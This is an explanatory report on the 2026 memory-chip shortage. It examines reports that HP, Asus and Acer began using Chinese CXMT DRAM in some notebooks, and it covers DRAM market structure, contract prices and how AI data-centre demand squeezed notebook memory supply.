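# HP, Asus and Acer's use of Chinese CXMT memory in the 2026 shortage

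## DRAM, the companies that make it, and how notebook makers buy it

On 4 August 2026 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that HP, Asus and Acer had begun using memory chips from the Chinese company ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) in some of their notebooks. The quantities were small and the few models were for sale outside the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Three major PC makers now using Chinese memory*. *HP, Asus and Acer reportedly turn to CXMT for laptop memory* (Wang, 2026) describes them as budget models. None of the three companies confirmed the report. It was news because big PC brands had until then bought this kind of chip almost entirely from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States, the "big three" of the memory business.

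### What the chips do

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chips serve as a computer's working memory. When someone opens a document, the notebook copies it from storage into DRAM, and the processor works on the copy because it can reach any part of DRAM in well under a millionth of a second. Each DRAM cell stores one bit as a charge in a microscopic capacitor. The memory is called "dynamic" because the charge leaks, so circuits on the chip must read and rewrite every cell many times a second. The contents are lost when the power goes off.

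Notebooks store files on a different chip, NAND flash, which keeps its data without power but takes far longer to read. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, also distinguishes between short-term and long-term memory. A notebook needs both kinds, and neither can replace the other. News stories about Chinese memory often mention CXMT together with Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which mainly makes flash, but the August report concerned DRAM.

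DRAM comes in several standards. DDR5 is the current one for ordinary PCs and servers. DDR stands for "double data rate", because the chip transfers data twice per clock cycle. In notebooks, DDR5 often sits on a small plug-in circuit board called a memory module. LPDDR5X is a low-power standard that runs at lower voltages to save battery power. Phone makers use it, as do makers of thin notebooks, who solder it to the main board. The two standards have different electrical interfaces, so a company whose notebook takes LPDDR5X can't use a supplier's spare DDR5 in it.

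High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a type of DRAM in which manufacturers stack the chips, wire them together vertically and place the stack right beside an AI processor. Notebooks do not use HBM, but it is made on the same silicon discs, called wafers, as notebook memory, so a wafer used for HBM cannot be used for notebook memory.

### How much of it a notebook needs

Notebook makers advertise memory in gigabytes, while chip makers count in gigabits. A byte is eight bits, so a notebook with 16 gigabytes holds 16 × 8 = 128 gigabits. The common DDR5 chip holds 16 gigabits, so the notebook needs 128 ÷ 16 = 8 chips.

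Kingston's *KF560S38IB-16TR* (2024) describes a 16-gigabyte DDR5 notebook module with eight "2G x 8-bit" chips. Each chip has roughly two billion locations that hold eight bits each, or 16 gigabits. The chips work in parallel, each supplying eight of the 64 bits that the module exchanges with the processor at once. ValueRAM's *KVR48S40BS6K2-16* reaches the same capacity with two smaller modules of four chips each. LPDDR5X may come in fewer packages, because manufacturers put several chips inside one package, but the chips' gigabits still have to add up to the total capacity.

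The average DRAM price in the third quarter of 2026 was $1.90 per gigabit, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research, cited by 박 (2026) in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24. At that price the eight chips cost about $243, which is a lot for one component of a cheap computer. A notebook maker's actual bill will differ, because the average includes server memory and other products that notebooks don't use. According to CSIS, DRAM accounts for up to 30 percent of the input costs of smartphones and laptops.

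On Counterpoint's figures, DRAM revenue in that quarter was about $200 billion. At $1.90 per gigabit, that is roughly 105 billion gigabits, enough for around 800 million notebooks with 16 gigabytes each. The PC industry sells fewer than 300 million machines a year. If the average PC has 16 gigabytes, PC makers take roughly a tenth of the world's DRAM. They are a sizeable group of customers, but far from the one that sets the terms.

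### Why so few companies make it

DRAM makers build to the same published standards, so a DDR5 chip from Samsung does much the same job as one from Micron, and a buyer who has approved both can choose on price. A maker's survival therefore depends heavily on its cost per bit.

Manufacturers lower that cost mainly by shrinking the memory cell, so that each wafer yields more bits. Each new generation of the process requires years of development and new equipment. Micron expected its latest generation, 1-gamma, to supply most of its output in the second half of 2026, and was already developing the next two, 1-delta and 1-epsilon. A company that misses a generation has to match its rivals' prices even though its chips cost more to make.

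Memory plants are also expensive to build. Fortune (2026) reported that SK Hynix and Samsung each plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on two new plants in South Korea. Micron is building two in Idaho, which according to CSIS will not open before 2027, and the US government has awarded the company more than $6 billion towards those and a third in New York. A newcomer would need money on this scale before selling any chips, and would also have to work around the incumbents' patents.

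Because plants take so long to build, the DRAM business swings between shortage and glut. When prices are high, every maker expands at about the same time, the new output arrives together, and prices collapse. The money for the plants has already been spent by then, so makers keep them running even at prices below full cost, and the weakest run out of cash. SK Hynix lists this cycle as a business risk in its US registration statement, according to Converge Digest. The German maker Qimonda went bankrupt in January 2009. Japan's Elpida went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it. By 2016, three surviving makers dominated the industry, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

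Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives the big three a combined 87 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from 94 percent a year earlier. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) lists shares from TrendForce, a Taiwanese firm that tracks memory prices, that add up to 87.1 percent for the third quarter. CSIS puts the three at 95 percent of global supply, and TechRadar's *Global memory shortage forces top PC makers like HP and Asus* repeats a PC company executive's remark to Nikkei in August that they held more than 90 percent. Both of these higher figures look about a year old. The market is still very concentrated. Nanya, a Taiwanese maker that relies on older kinds of DRAM, took in $4.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while Samsung took in $72.8 billion.

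Samsung is the largest of the three and is also a customer for its own memory, which it uses in its smartphones. SK Hynix is the main memory supplier to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors. CSIS judges that SK Hynix has shifted furthest from conventional DRAM towards HBM. Micron is the only memory manufacturer based in the United States, although it makes less than 2 percent of its memory there.

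CXMT ranks fourth among the world's DRAM makers. Zhu Yiming, whose earlier company GigaDevice designed flash chips, launched it in 2016 with the city government of Hefei, in eastern China. SemiAnalysis traces its core technology to the bankrupt Qimonda. Its customers include Huawei, the Chinese electronics group. The Pentagon has CXMT on its 1260H list of companies that it says are tied to China's military, but the listing does not in itself ban commercial purchases.

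### How a notebook maker gets its memory

A company the size of HP negotiates directly with DRAM makers. They agree on a contract price, commonly for one quarter, and the buyer takes delivery over the following months. Smaller firms, and large ones that run short, can buy on the open market at the spot price, which changes daily. Most DRAM is sold under contract, so the contract price matters more to a notebook's cost, while the spot price reflects changes in demand sooner.

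Contract and spot prices both rose sharply in 2026. In February TrendForce forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise by 90 to 95 percent in the first quarter alone, as I-Connect007 reported. By December it was forecasting a slower rise of 10 to 15 percent for the fourth quarter, on top of the earlier increases. Published figures for longer periods do not agree. TechRadar reports that spot prices rose by 400 percent or more in a year, to at least five times the old price. *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter, 2026) reports that DRAM prices had roughly quadrupled since the previous autumn, and Semafor's *Major PC makers turn to China’s CXMT amid memory shortage* (2026) reports that they had tripled in eighteen months.

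In a shortage, though, a buyer can accept the price and still not get the chips. When a DRAM maker cannot serve everyone, it decides how much of its output to promise each customer, a share known as the customer's allocation. TrendForce wrote in February that the big cloud companies were willing to pay more to secure supply, so other buyers had to match them or lose allocation. Kim Woo-hyun, SK Hynix's chief financial officer, said in April that customers now saw securing enough volume as a bigger concern than price, according to Digital Today.

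A PC maker that is allocated too little memory must choose which notebooks get it. TechRadar reports that PC makers have favoured their premium models, where the profit per machine is larger. That would fit with CXMT's chips appearing in budget notebooks, though the connection is only an inference.

The largest buyers have gone further and signed contracts that secure supply for years. Micron's Strategic Customer Agreements run from 2026 through 2030. Fortune (2026) explained in June that these are take-or-pay contracts, in which the customer commits to a volume and must pay even if it no longer wants the chips. Each contract sets a price ceiling near the level of spring 2026 and a floor that, by Micron's estimate, would still earn it better margins than the best quarter of any earlier boom. Customers had put up $22 billion in deposits and letters of credit as security. TrendForce estimates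 that long-term agreements with price ceilings now cover nearly half of what buyers purchase. Buyers without such an agreement bid for the remaining supply with no cap on the price.

Other companies may come between the chip maker and the notebook maker. Module makers such as Kingston buy DRAM chips, mount them on circuit boards, test them and sell the modules under their own names. Kingston's data sheet lists the number and layout of the chips on its module but not their manufacturer. The origin of the chips has become a sensitive matter. In July another module maker, Patriot, wrote to Tom's Hardware that none of its products contained CXMT chips, according to an update to the site's article *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*.

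HP, Asus and Acer also leave most of their notebook assembly to contract manufacturers, including Taiwan's Quanta and Compal, which run large factories in China. The brands ordinarily arrange the supply of key components such as memory themselves, but the shortage loosened that arrangement. Tom's Hardware's *Leading PC manufacturers considering using Chinese memory chips, report claims* relayed Nikkei's February report that Acer and Asus were asking their Chinese partners to find Chinese-made memory, and called this a departure from the usual practice. Asus's request covered some notebook projects, according to Deccan Chronicle's *HP, Dell, Acer and Asus Mull Using Chinese Memory Chips*. The brands hoped the manufacturers' own supply connections would open up more sources, according to a Nikkei passage quoted by Wccftech. A notebook can therefore contain a CXMT chip even if its brand has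 never signed a contract with CXMT.

### Main events, February to December 2026

- 5 February: Nikkei Asia reports that HP, Dell, Acer and Asus are considering Chinese memory for the first time; Reuters' *HP, Dell, Acer and Asus mull using Chinese memory chips* (2026) cannot verify it.
- February: the Pentagon takes CXMT off the 1260H list and then puts it back, according to CSIS, without explanation for the removal.
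- June: Micron announces its Strategic Customer Agreements.
- 17 July: Lee (2026), in *PC brands reportedly rush to secure CXMT memory*, cites supply-chain sources on a rush of orders that fills CXMT's books to the end of 2027.
- July: US lawmakers press for a ban on Chinese memory chips, while Apple and other American companies seek to buy them.
- Late July: CXMT's shares start trading in Shanghai and surge 466 percent, as reported in PC Gamer's *Chinese RAM is reportedly landing in laptops from HP, Asus and Acer*.
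- 4 August: Nikkei Asia reports that HP, Asus and Acer have begun using CXMT's DRAM.
- 3 September: Counterpoint puts CXMT at 10 percent of second-quarter DRAM revenue, its first double-digit share, according to Financial News' *China’s CXMT Surpasses 10% DRAM Market Share* (2026).
- 30 October: CXMT reports third-quarter revenue of 118.7 billion yuan, about seven times the figure of a year earlier, according to 박.
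- 1 December: Evertiq publishes TrendForce's third-quarter figures, with DRAM revenue at a little over $192 billion and contract prices still rising.

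## What was reported about HP, Asus and Acer

Almost all the evidence for the purchases comes from two Nikkei Asia articles from February and August 2026, both based mainly on unnamed sources. The first described tests and plans, and the second reported that the chips were already in notebooks.

### The February report

On 5 February Nikkei reported that HP, Dell, Acer and Asus were considering Chinese memory chips for the first time. A long summary by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, *HP, Dell, Acer, and Asus consider using Chinese memory chips*, gives the number of people behind each claim.

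| Company | What Nikkei's sources described | Unnamed sources | Reply to Nikkei |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP | Testing CXMT's DRAM. Would watch the market until about mid-2026, then probably buy for markets outside the US if supply stayed tight and prices kept rising | Three | No response |
| Dell | Testing CXMT's DRAM, for fear that prices would rise throughout 2026 | One | Declined to comment |
| Acer | Open to Chinese-made memory if its Chinese contract manufacturers bought it | Three | A statement that named no supplier |
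| Asus | Had asked its Chinese manufacturing partners to help find memory for some notebook projects | Two | Declined to comment |

The claim about HP is the most specific of the four. It included a date, a condition and a restriction to markets outside the United States, all relevant to what Nikkei reported in August.

The claim about Dell comes from one person, and Taiwan News noted in its summary that Dell's tests did not guarantee a purchase. Taiwan News also wrote that Dell saw CXMT as a potential "lifesaver" for consumer electronics, while UNN attributed that hope to several PC makers. The retellings of both Nikkei articles contain several small discrepancies like this one.

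Acer had come to rely on Chinese contractors for design as well as production to cut costs, so having those contractors buy the memory would have fit how it already worked. Its chairman, Jason Chen, had recently told reporters on the record that new Chinese capacity would help relieve the shortage, but he did not say Acer planned to buy any of the memory.

The phrase "for the first time" applied only to these four brands. Lenovo, a Chinese company and the world's largest PC seller, already used CXMT's products, according to UNN's summary. An executive at a gaming PC maker told Nikkei not to expect much relief for anyone else, because Huawei and Lenovo would get most of the new Chinese output. The executive also said that approving a new supplier normally takes about two quarters. Two quarters from early February is early August, when the second article appeared.

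Reuters put the February report to all four companies and got no immediate answer from any of them.

### February to July

Later in February, HP's interim chief executive, Bruce Broussard, told investors on an earnings call that the company had "qualified new suppliers" and halved the time it needs to qualify new material, according to Tom's Hardware's *HP says memory costs doubled in one quarter*. This fits Nikkei's account but does not prove it, since Broussard did not name the suppliers in the remarks that the press quoted. PC Gamer's *HP warns that memory now makes up around 35% of the cost* speculated that they might be Chinese. They could equally have been makers of flash storage, or module makers that buy their DRAM from the big three.

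Broussard also said that long-term agreements covered HP's memory requirements for fiscal 2026, which ended on 31 October. If that is right, HP did not need CXMT's chips to keep building notebooks through the summer. It could have bought some anyway as a supplement or to prepare for 2027, but probably only in small quantities.

In June, the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese memory brands ditch Samsung and Micron* reported that Corsair, which sells memory modules to people who build their own PCs, had put CXMT's chips in some of its products, while HP and Dell had only begun qualifying them. A line above the text overstated this by describing all three companies as "already adopting" Chinese DDR5 chips. The article is therefore no evidence that HP was using CXMT's memory in June, or that Dell has used it at all.

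Lee's July report of a rush of orders is the closest to a second line of evidence, because it came from the PC supply-chain contacts of another publication, DIGITIMES. Washington had planned to put CXMT on the Entity List, which would have barred US exports to it without a licence, but had never announced the step. US-China relations were easing, and Apple was said to have tested CXMT's memory and lobbied the US government. According to these contacts, PC brands rushed to order because they took all this as a sign that Washington might accept their buying from CXMT.

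This makes Nikkei's August report more plausible, though an order doesn't show that any memory was delivered. The two publications may also share some sources, because the notebook supply chain is a small community.

### The August report

Lauly Li and Cheng Ting-Fang wrote the second article, "HP, Asus and Acer begin using CXMT chips amid memory shortage". According to Tom's Hardware, they cited sources familiar with the matter and reported that "many" major PC makers had recently finished qualifying CXMT's DRAM. TechRadar and The Asia Business Daily's *Memory Chip Shortage... "Global PC Makers Begin Adopting China’s CXMT Products"* both put the end of qualification around the middle of the year. "Many" suggests more than three companies, but these accounts name only HP, Asus and Acer.

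The same unnamed sources said the PC makers had started using the chips. They described both the number of chips and the number of notebook models as "very limited".

They also said that the models were for markets outside the United States. HP's reported plan in February had the same restriction, so two rounds of reporting support this claim, at least for HP.

The description of the machines as budget notebooks is less well supported than the claim about US sales. Wang attributes it to Nikkei and TechRadar mentions it in passing, but Tom's Hardware, PC Gamer and The Asia Business Daily leave it out of their summaries. It is plausible, since PC makers were keeping their scarce memory for premium models.

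Nikkei's most important source here is a supply chain manager who works with HP and Asus, who said the companies did not want to neglect a potentially important source of memory while the market was so tight. An executive at an unnamed PC company attributed the small quantities to fear of offending the big three memory makers. Another source told Nikkei that CXMT's memory was no cheaper than Samsung's. Neither TechRadar nor Tom's Hardware mentions anyone with similar ties to Acer.

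Several outlets repeated the phrase "unprecedented memory shortage". TechNode's *Sources say HP, Asus, and Acer begin adopting CXMT memory chips* (2026) and the headline in Tom's Hardware both attribute the wording to Nikkei's report, not to HP, Asus or Acer.

By 5 August the story had appeared in Taiwan, South Korea, Britain and the United States, among other places. Semafor carried it in its daily newsletter. The outlets were relaying one article, so the breadth of coverage adds no evidence. Some also made the story sound more certain than it was. TechRadar, for example, states as fact in its opening summary that the three companies "have qualified and begun shipping" CXMT's DRAM, and attributes this to Nikkei only in the text below. The Asia Business Daily dates the article to 5 August, although Wang and others had already covered it on the 4th. The time difference between Seoul and the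 other outlets' locations does not fully explain this discrepancy, which is unimportant.

There are still good reasons to believe the report. The claim is modest, involving only a few chips in a few models. It also matches what Nikkei had said HP would do, and roughly when. The condition attached to HP's plan had been met, since memory was still scarce and prices were still rising.

The February and August reports match, but both come from the same newspaper, which is the main reason for caution. If its contacts at HP were wrong in February about how serious the tests were, they could have been wrong again in August. People in the supply chain may also have their own reasons to talk. A PC maker is in a better position to bargain with Samsung if Samsung thinks it has another supplier, and CXMT's shares had begun trading only the week before. However, the same sources said PC makers were anxious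 to keep their use of CXMT quiet, which would be an odd thing to tell a newspaper to put pressure on Samsung. The report's main claim is probably right, and is more likely to be right about HP and Asus than about Acer.

### What the companies said

Acer was the only one of the three to give Nikkei a substantive reply. It said it did not disclose its suppliers but kept "in close contact with multiple global manufacturers and suppliers" to adjust to changing component prices. It added that working with several suppliers made its supply chain more resilient. Acer neither confirmed nor denied that it was using CXMT's chips.

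Acer did not deny the report, which Tom's Hardware thought notable, but its statement does not show whether the alleged purchase took place. Acer had sent Nikkei practically the same words in February, as the version in UNN's summary shows, when by Nikkei's account it was still only open to the idea of Chinese memory.

Accounts of how HP and Asus responded to requests for comment contradict each other. PC Gamer reported that Asus declined to comment and that HP and CXMT did not respond. TechRadar reported that HP declined and Asus did not respond. Tom's Hardware wrote that only Acer had responded, which conflicts with both accounts unless declining to comment does not count as a response. PC Gamer's version is slightly more likely because it matches what the two companies did in February. One of the writers may have swapped the names.

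HP and Asus neither confirm nor deny using CXMT's memory in any of the accounts. This silence is normal, because notebook brands seldom say whose DRAM is in a given machine and often change suppliers during a model's life. The Pentagon's listing of CXMT and the two companies' dependence on the big three memory makers gave them further reasons to keep quiet.

Other companies have been more open. Gigabyte, which makes motherboards for desktop PCs, has announced support for CXMT's memory, according to Tom's Hardware. But Gigabyte was only telling customers that modules with these chips would work in its boards, and did not have to say that it had bought any.

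### Models, quantities and countries

Tom's Hardware, TechRadar, PC Gamer and The Asia Business Daily summarise the August article in some detail. None of them gives a model name, the type of DRAM, a list of countries where the machines are sold, or a figure from Nikkei's sources for the number of chips or notebooks.

The only figure in circulation comes from TechRadar, which referred to "a few thousand budget laptops in Europe and Asia" when arguing that the big three had little to worry about in the short term. The passage is commentary and gives no source for the number or the two continents, so the figure is best read as a guess.

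TechRadar's guess could be far too low. One in a thousand of the PCs sold worldwide each year would be nearly 300,000 machines, roughly a hundred times its figure, and a buyer could still fairly call that "very limited". By contrast, 5,000 notebooks with 16 gigabytes of DDR5 each would need only 40,000 of the common 16-gigabit chips, and it would make little sense to spend two quarters approving a supplier for that order alone. If the quantities are that small, the notebooks are better understood as a trial, which is close to TechRadar's view that the PC makers were securing the option to buy more later.

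TechRadar also described HP, Asus and Acer as three of the five largest PC vendors. According to UNN, Nikkei had ranked Asus fifth and Acer sixth in February. Rankings change from quarter to quarter, so the two reports may differ because of their dates and not because of an error.

CXMT makes both DDR5 and LPDDR5X, so the machines could have used either. If they used soldered LPDDR5X, engineers would have had to approve the chips for each main board design.

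It is also unclear from the reports who bought the chips. All three brands had reportedly qualified CXMT's DRAM by August, but the manufacturers that build for Acer and Asus may have bought it themselves. Any of those manufacturers that also build for Chinese brands may already have had CXMT as a supplier.

### After August

On 24 November HP's executives held a call with analysts about the company's results for the quarter that ended on 31 October. Alspach (2026) covered the call for the trade publication CRN in *HP’s AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates*. Karen Parkhill, the chief financial officer, said that memory and storage made up close to 40 percent of the cost of materials in HP's PCs, up from 15 to 18 percent at the start of the fiscal year. Press reports in February had put memory alone at 35 percent, but that figure very likely included storage too, because the reports gave the same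 earlier range of 15 to 18 percent.

Parkhill expected these costs to keep rising in fiscal 2027, though more slowly. HP's reported reason for turning to CXMT was therefore as strong in November as it had been in the summer. Alspach's account of the call does not mention CXMT, but this is weak evidence either way, because HP was unlikely to name a supplier on a Pentagon list to financial analysts.

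Dell's position is less clear. Nikkei's one source said Dell was testing CXMT's memory in February, but Dell was not among the three users the newspaper named in August. Its tests may have failed or taken longer than HP's, or Dell may have approved the chips and decided not to order any.

Inspecting the memory modules could settle some of this without the companies' help. A DDR5 module carries a small chip that records who made its DRAM, and free programs can display that record. This record revealed CXMT's chips in one of Corsair's products. HotHardware's *Corsair Taps Chinese CXMT DRAM to Combat Brutal 2026 Memory Shortage* describes screenshots from two such programs, CPU-Z and HWiNFO64, and gives the part number of the 32-gigabyte kit they came from.

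The owner of an HP, Asus or Acer notebook with a DDR5 module could make the same check in a minute. If the memory is soldered, the surest method is to open the case and read the markings on the chips. A screenshot of the check or a photograph of the chips, together with the model number, would be stronger evidence than anything in the published accounts of Nikkei's two articles. It would apply only to that machine, because notebook makers often use several DRAM suppliers for one model.

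## How AI demand left notebook makers short of memory

Notebook makers ran short of memory in 2026 even though the world's DRAM output was growing. In June, Micron forecast that the industry would ship over 20 percent more bits in 2026 than in 2025, after similar growth the year before. Data centres' consumption was growing faster, and Micron expected them to take more than twice as much DRAM and flash as in 2024. Two years of growth at the forecast rate would raise DRAM output by roughly 50 percent. If data centres took half of all DRAM in 2024, doubling their consumption would use up that entire increase, leaving the makers of notebooks, phones and cars to share the same amount as before.

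### Why AI servers need two kinds of DRAM

The largest AI models contain hundreds of billions of numbers, called parameters, and an AI processor has to read a large part of them from memory for every word or so that the model produces. The processor can calculate much faster than ordinary DRAM can supply the parameters. HBM supplies them faster through a far wider connection. A stack of the current generation, HBM4, transfers 2,048 bits at once, compared with 64 for an ordinary notebook module.

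AI servers also contain ordinary processors, which use conventional DRAM to prepare the data and run the rest of the software. Demand for these processors grew in 2026 with the spread of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs. Micron said data centres were adding whole racks of them for agents, and raised its forecast for server shipment growth from the low double digits to the high teens.

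Data centres have begun to use low-power memory too. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) reports that its low-power server modules use a third as much power as DDR modules, and mentions racks with more than 50 terabytes of low-power memory. One of these racks holds as much memory as 3,000 notebooks with 16 gigabytes each. Thin notebooks use chips of the same family, so their makers still compete with data centres for memory if they choose LPDDR5X over DDR5.

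TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that cloud companies' capital spending will rise by 98 percent in 2026 and by another 50 percent in 2027, with DRAM and flash making up 47 percent of the total in the first year and 68 percent in the second. If 2025 spending is set at 100, memory would account for 93 of 198 in 2026 and 202 of 297 in 2027, while spending on everything else, including buildings and processors, would fall from 105 to 95. The entire increase in 2027 would therefore go to memory, though part of it would pay for higher prices rather than more chips.

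### The HBM trade ratio

A plant that switches to HBM produces fewer bits, because HBM chips need extra area for their vertical connections and wide interface, and one faulty chip can spoil a whole stack. The trade ratio is memory makers' term for the number of DDR5 bits they give up for each bit of HBM. In December 2025 Micron put it at 3 to 1 and said that it "only increases with future generations of HBM".

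If a maker processes 100,000 wafers a month, all for DDR5, and then moves 20,000 of them to HBM, its output of conventional DRAM falls by 20 percent. If it takes three HBM wafers to yield as many bits as one DDR5 wafer, the 20,000 HBM wafers yield as many bits as 6,667 DDR5 wafers. Total output is then equivalent to 86,667 DDR5 wafers, a fall of about 13 percent.

Notebook makers can't use HBM, so the 20 percent cut in conventional DRAM matters more to them, and their own loss may be larger. If servers had been taking half of the conventional DRAM and still get the same amount, the supply left for other customers falls 40 percent, from the output of 50,000 wafers to that of 30,000.

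The ratio has probably risen since. In June, S&P Global (2026) quoted a Micron executive as saying that HBM needs more than three times the wafer capacity per bit and that the figure is increasing. There is weaker evidence, from Dafinchi's automated summary of an earlier Micron call, *MU (2025 - Q3)*, that the ratio for HBM4 is moving towards 4. At 4 to 1, the maker in the example would need about 26,700 wafers to produce the same amount of HBM, and its conventional output would fall by 27 percent.

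These numbers are all Micron's, and Samsung's and SK Hynix's ratios may differ. In March 2025, well before the shortage became news, Micron told investors that the trade ratio was among the factors "constraining non-HBM DRAM supply".

### Why memory makers put data centres first

At the end of 2025, memory makers favoured data centres because they were more profitable customers. For the quarter from September to November, Micron reported a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of 66 percent for its cloud memory unit, compared with 54 percent for the unit that sells memory for phones and PCs.

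In the quarter from March to May 2026, Micron's margin on phone and PC memory reached 87 percent, overtaking the cloud unit's 83 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reported that the phone and PC margin rose again in the summer quarter, when that unit had Micron's highest margin and was the only one to ship less memory than before.

At current and forecast prices, HBM no longer looks like the better use of a wafer. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). For each gigabit of HBM4, a maker gives up three gigabits of DDR5, which would bring in $5.70 at the average DRAM price for the third quarter of 2026, $1.90 per gigabit. HBM also has the extra cost of stacking the chips. The comparison is rough because the average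 price covers all kinds of DRAM.

Contracts are a large part of why makers have not switched back. By December 2025, before most of the rise in conventional memory prices, Micron had agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 supply of HBM. Most of its 2027 HBM is now under contract too, at much higher prices that narrow the gap in margins, according to 鲍's *美光电话会*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn on Micron's 30 September call.

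Micron also said on the call that customers had already committed to more than 75 percent of its output for 2027. The number of its multi-year agreements had grown from 16 in June to 26, worth about $150 billion. Some makers of consumer devices have signed such agreements, but the take-or-pay terms are a much bigger risk for a PC company with falling sales than for a cloud company that plans to double its spending. The terms protect the memory maker against the next glut.

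In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory and drives under its consumer brand, Crucial, which people bought in shops to upgrade their own PCs. Shipments would end in February 2026. Micron wanted the supply for larger customers in faster-growing markets. HP, Asus and Acer did not lose a supplier, because they buy from Micron through other channels.

### Why new plants take years

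Memory makers responded to the shortage by spending more. In December 2025 Micron planned to invest about $20 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, and by June it had raised that to $27 billion. It now plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027. Most of the increase is for new buildings.

Constructing the buildings is the slow part of adding memory production. A chip plant needs a cleanroom, a very large hall with filtered air, before any equipment can go in. In June, Micron blamed delays on long construction times, a shortage of skilled workers, permits and the need for more electricity. It expects the first wafers from one Idaho plant in mid-2027 and from the next in late 2028. Wafers spend months in production, so finished chips will arrive later. Micron's New York plant will not supply memory until 2030 or later.

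Memory makers have some quicker ways to increase output. Micron bought an existing plant at Tongluo in Taiwan and expects significant shipments from it in mid-2027. Makers can also shrink the memory cell, but each new process generation now adds fewer bits per wafer than the last one did. Some are converting flash cleanrooms to DRAM, but this only partly helps notebook makers, because they also need flash. Flash contract prices were forecast to rise by 15 to 20 percent in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

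### Prices from late 2025 to late 2026

No single public series covers the whole period, so the table combines company results, TrendForce's forecasts and press reports. The figures for the second and third quarters come from Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), which relays a TrendForce summary of press reports. TrendForce's own forecast for the fourth quarter comes from *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), an article for the Taiwanese site Newtalk. Samsung's fourth-quarter increase comes from TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ* (2026).

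| Period | Rise on previous quarter | Product and type of price | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept–Nov 2025 | About 20% | All Micron DRAM, average selling price | Company result |
| Jan–March 2026 | 90–95% | Conventional DRAM, contract | Forecast from February |
| March–May 2026 | Just over 60% | All Micron DRAM, average selling price | Company result |
| April–June 2026 | About 80% | DRAM, contract | Press reports |
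| July–Sept 2026 | About 40% | DRAM, contract | Press reports |
| Oct–Dec 2026 | 10–15% | Conventional DRAM, contract | Forecast from September |
| Oct–Dec 2026 | About 20% | DRAM, contract | Press reports |
| Oct–Dec 2026 | About 20% | Samsung DRAM, including HBM | Press report |

The fourth-quarter figures may conflict less than they appear to, because HBM and server memory led the increase at Samsung, while TrendForce's forecast of 10 to 15 percent excludes HBM. Notebook makers are probably seeing an increase closer to TrendForce's lower figure.

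If the February forecast was right, contract prices in the summer of 2026 were nearly five times those of late 2025 (multiplying the rises for the first three quarters gives 1.9 × 1.8 × 1.4, or about 4.8). Micron's results suggest a somewhat smaller rise. Its DRAM revenue grew by a factor of 2.9, from $10.8 billion in the quarter to November to $31.3 billion in the quarter to May, mostly because of price. The contract figures for roughly the same period imply a factor of 3.4. Micron's average price includes HBM it had sold earlier at fixed prices, which could explain the difference.

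The spot price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from around $7 in September 2025 to more than $25 by early December, according to TrendForce's price tracker. The contract price did not catch up until the following summer.

This timing helps explain why press figures conflict. TechRadar reported that spot prices rose 400 percent or more in a year, which fits the tracker. Akhter wrote that prices had quadrupled since the previous autumn, without specifying spot or contract prices, but the figure would fit contract prices around the middle of 2026. Semafor reported that prices had tripled in eighteen months, also without specifying the product or price type. That increase looks too small for either market by August and may come from older data.

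### The memory in one notebook

The memory chips for a 16-gigabyte notebook cost $243 in the third quarter of 2026, 4.8 times as much as in late 2025, which implies an earlier price of about $51. The memory in an 8-gigabyte notebook in the summer of 2026 was therefore worth more than twice as much as the memory in a 16-gigabyte notebook three quarters earlier.

Memory and storage rose from 15–18 percent of HP's material costs to nearly 40 percent. If its other parts cost the same as before, HP was paying three to four times as much for memory and storage, and its total material cost per PC had risen by about 40 percent. The increase for memory and storage is smaller than market prices imply for DRAM alone. HP's long-term agreements may have limited it, and the company may also have put less memory in some machines.

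HP's chief executive at the time, Enrique Lores, told investors in November 2025 that the company would respond to memory costs by adding suppliers, reducing the memory in some products and raising prices. HP's reported move to CXMT fits the first measure.

### Effects on PCs

In December 2025 the market research firm IDC wrote that Lenovo, Dell, HP, Acer and Asus had warned customers to expect price increases of 15 to 20 percent. Those warnings came before most of the rise in contract prices.

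Brands could also save about $120 per notebook, at the third-quarter price, by cutting memory from 16 to 8 gigabytes. TrendForce predicted in December 2025 that 8 gigabytes would again become common in cheaper notebooks. However, notebooks with 8 gigabytes can't carry Microsoft's Copilot+ label for AI PCs, which requires 16. According to 蘇, some PC brands were also considering saving money by returning to GDDR6, an older type of graphics memory, although its makers are phasing it out.

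PC makers favoured premium models, in which a given rise in cost is a smaller part of the price. Micron expected the PC industry to sell fewer machines in 2026 but earn more revenue, because buyers of expensive models were still willing to pay.

PC shipments held up until the summer and then fell sharply. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) reports shipments of 62.7 million in the third quarter, down 20.1 percent from a year earlier, after a 3.8 percent decline in the second. Slashdot's *Q3 2026 Was Historically Bad For PC Shipments* (2026) quotes a PCMag report that this was the worst third-quarter fall IDC had recorded and that shipments from Lenovo, HP and Dell each fell by more than 20 percent. EconoTimes' *Global PC Shipments Fall 21% as Lenovo Keeps Its Q3 Market Lead* (2026) gives a separate count with a lower total, 57 million, perhaps because it uses a narrower definition of a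 PC, but almost the same decline, 21 percent.

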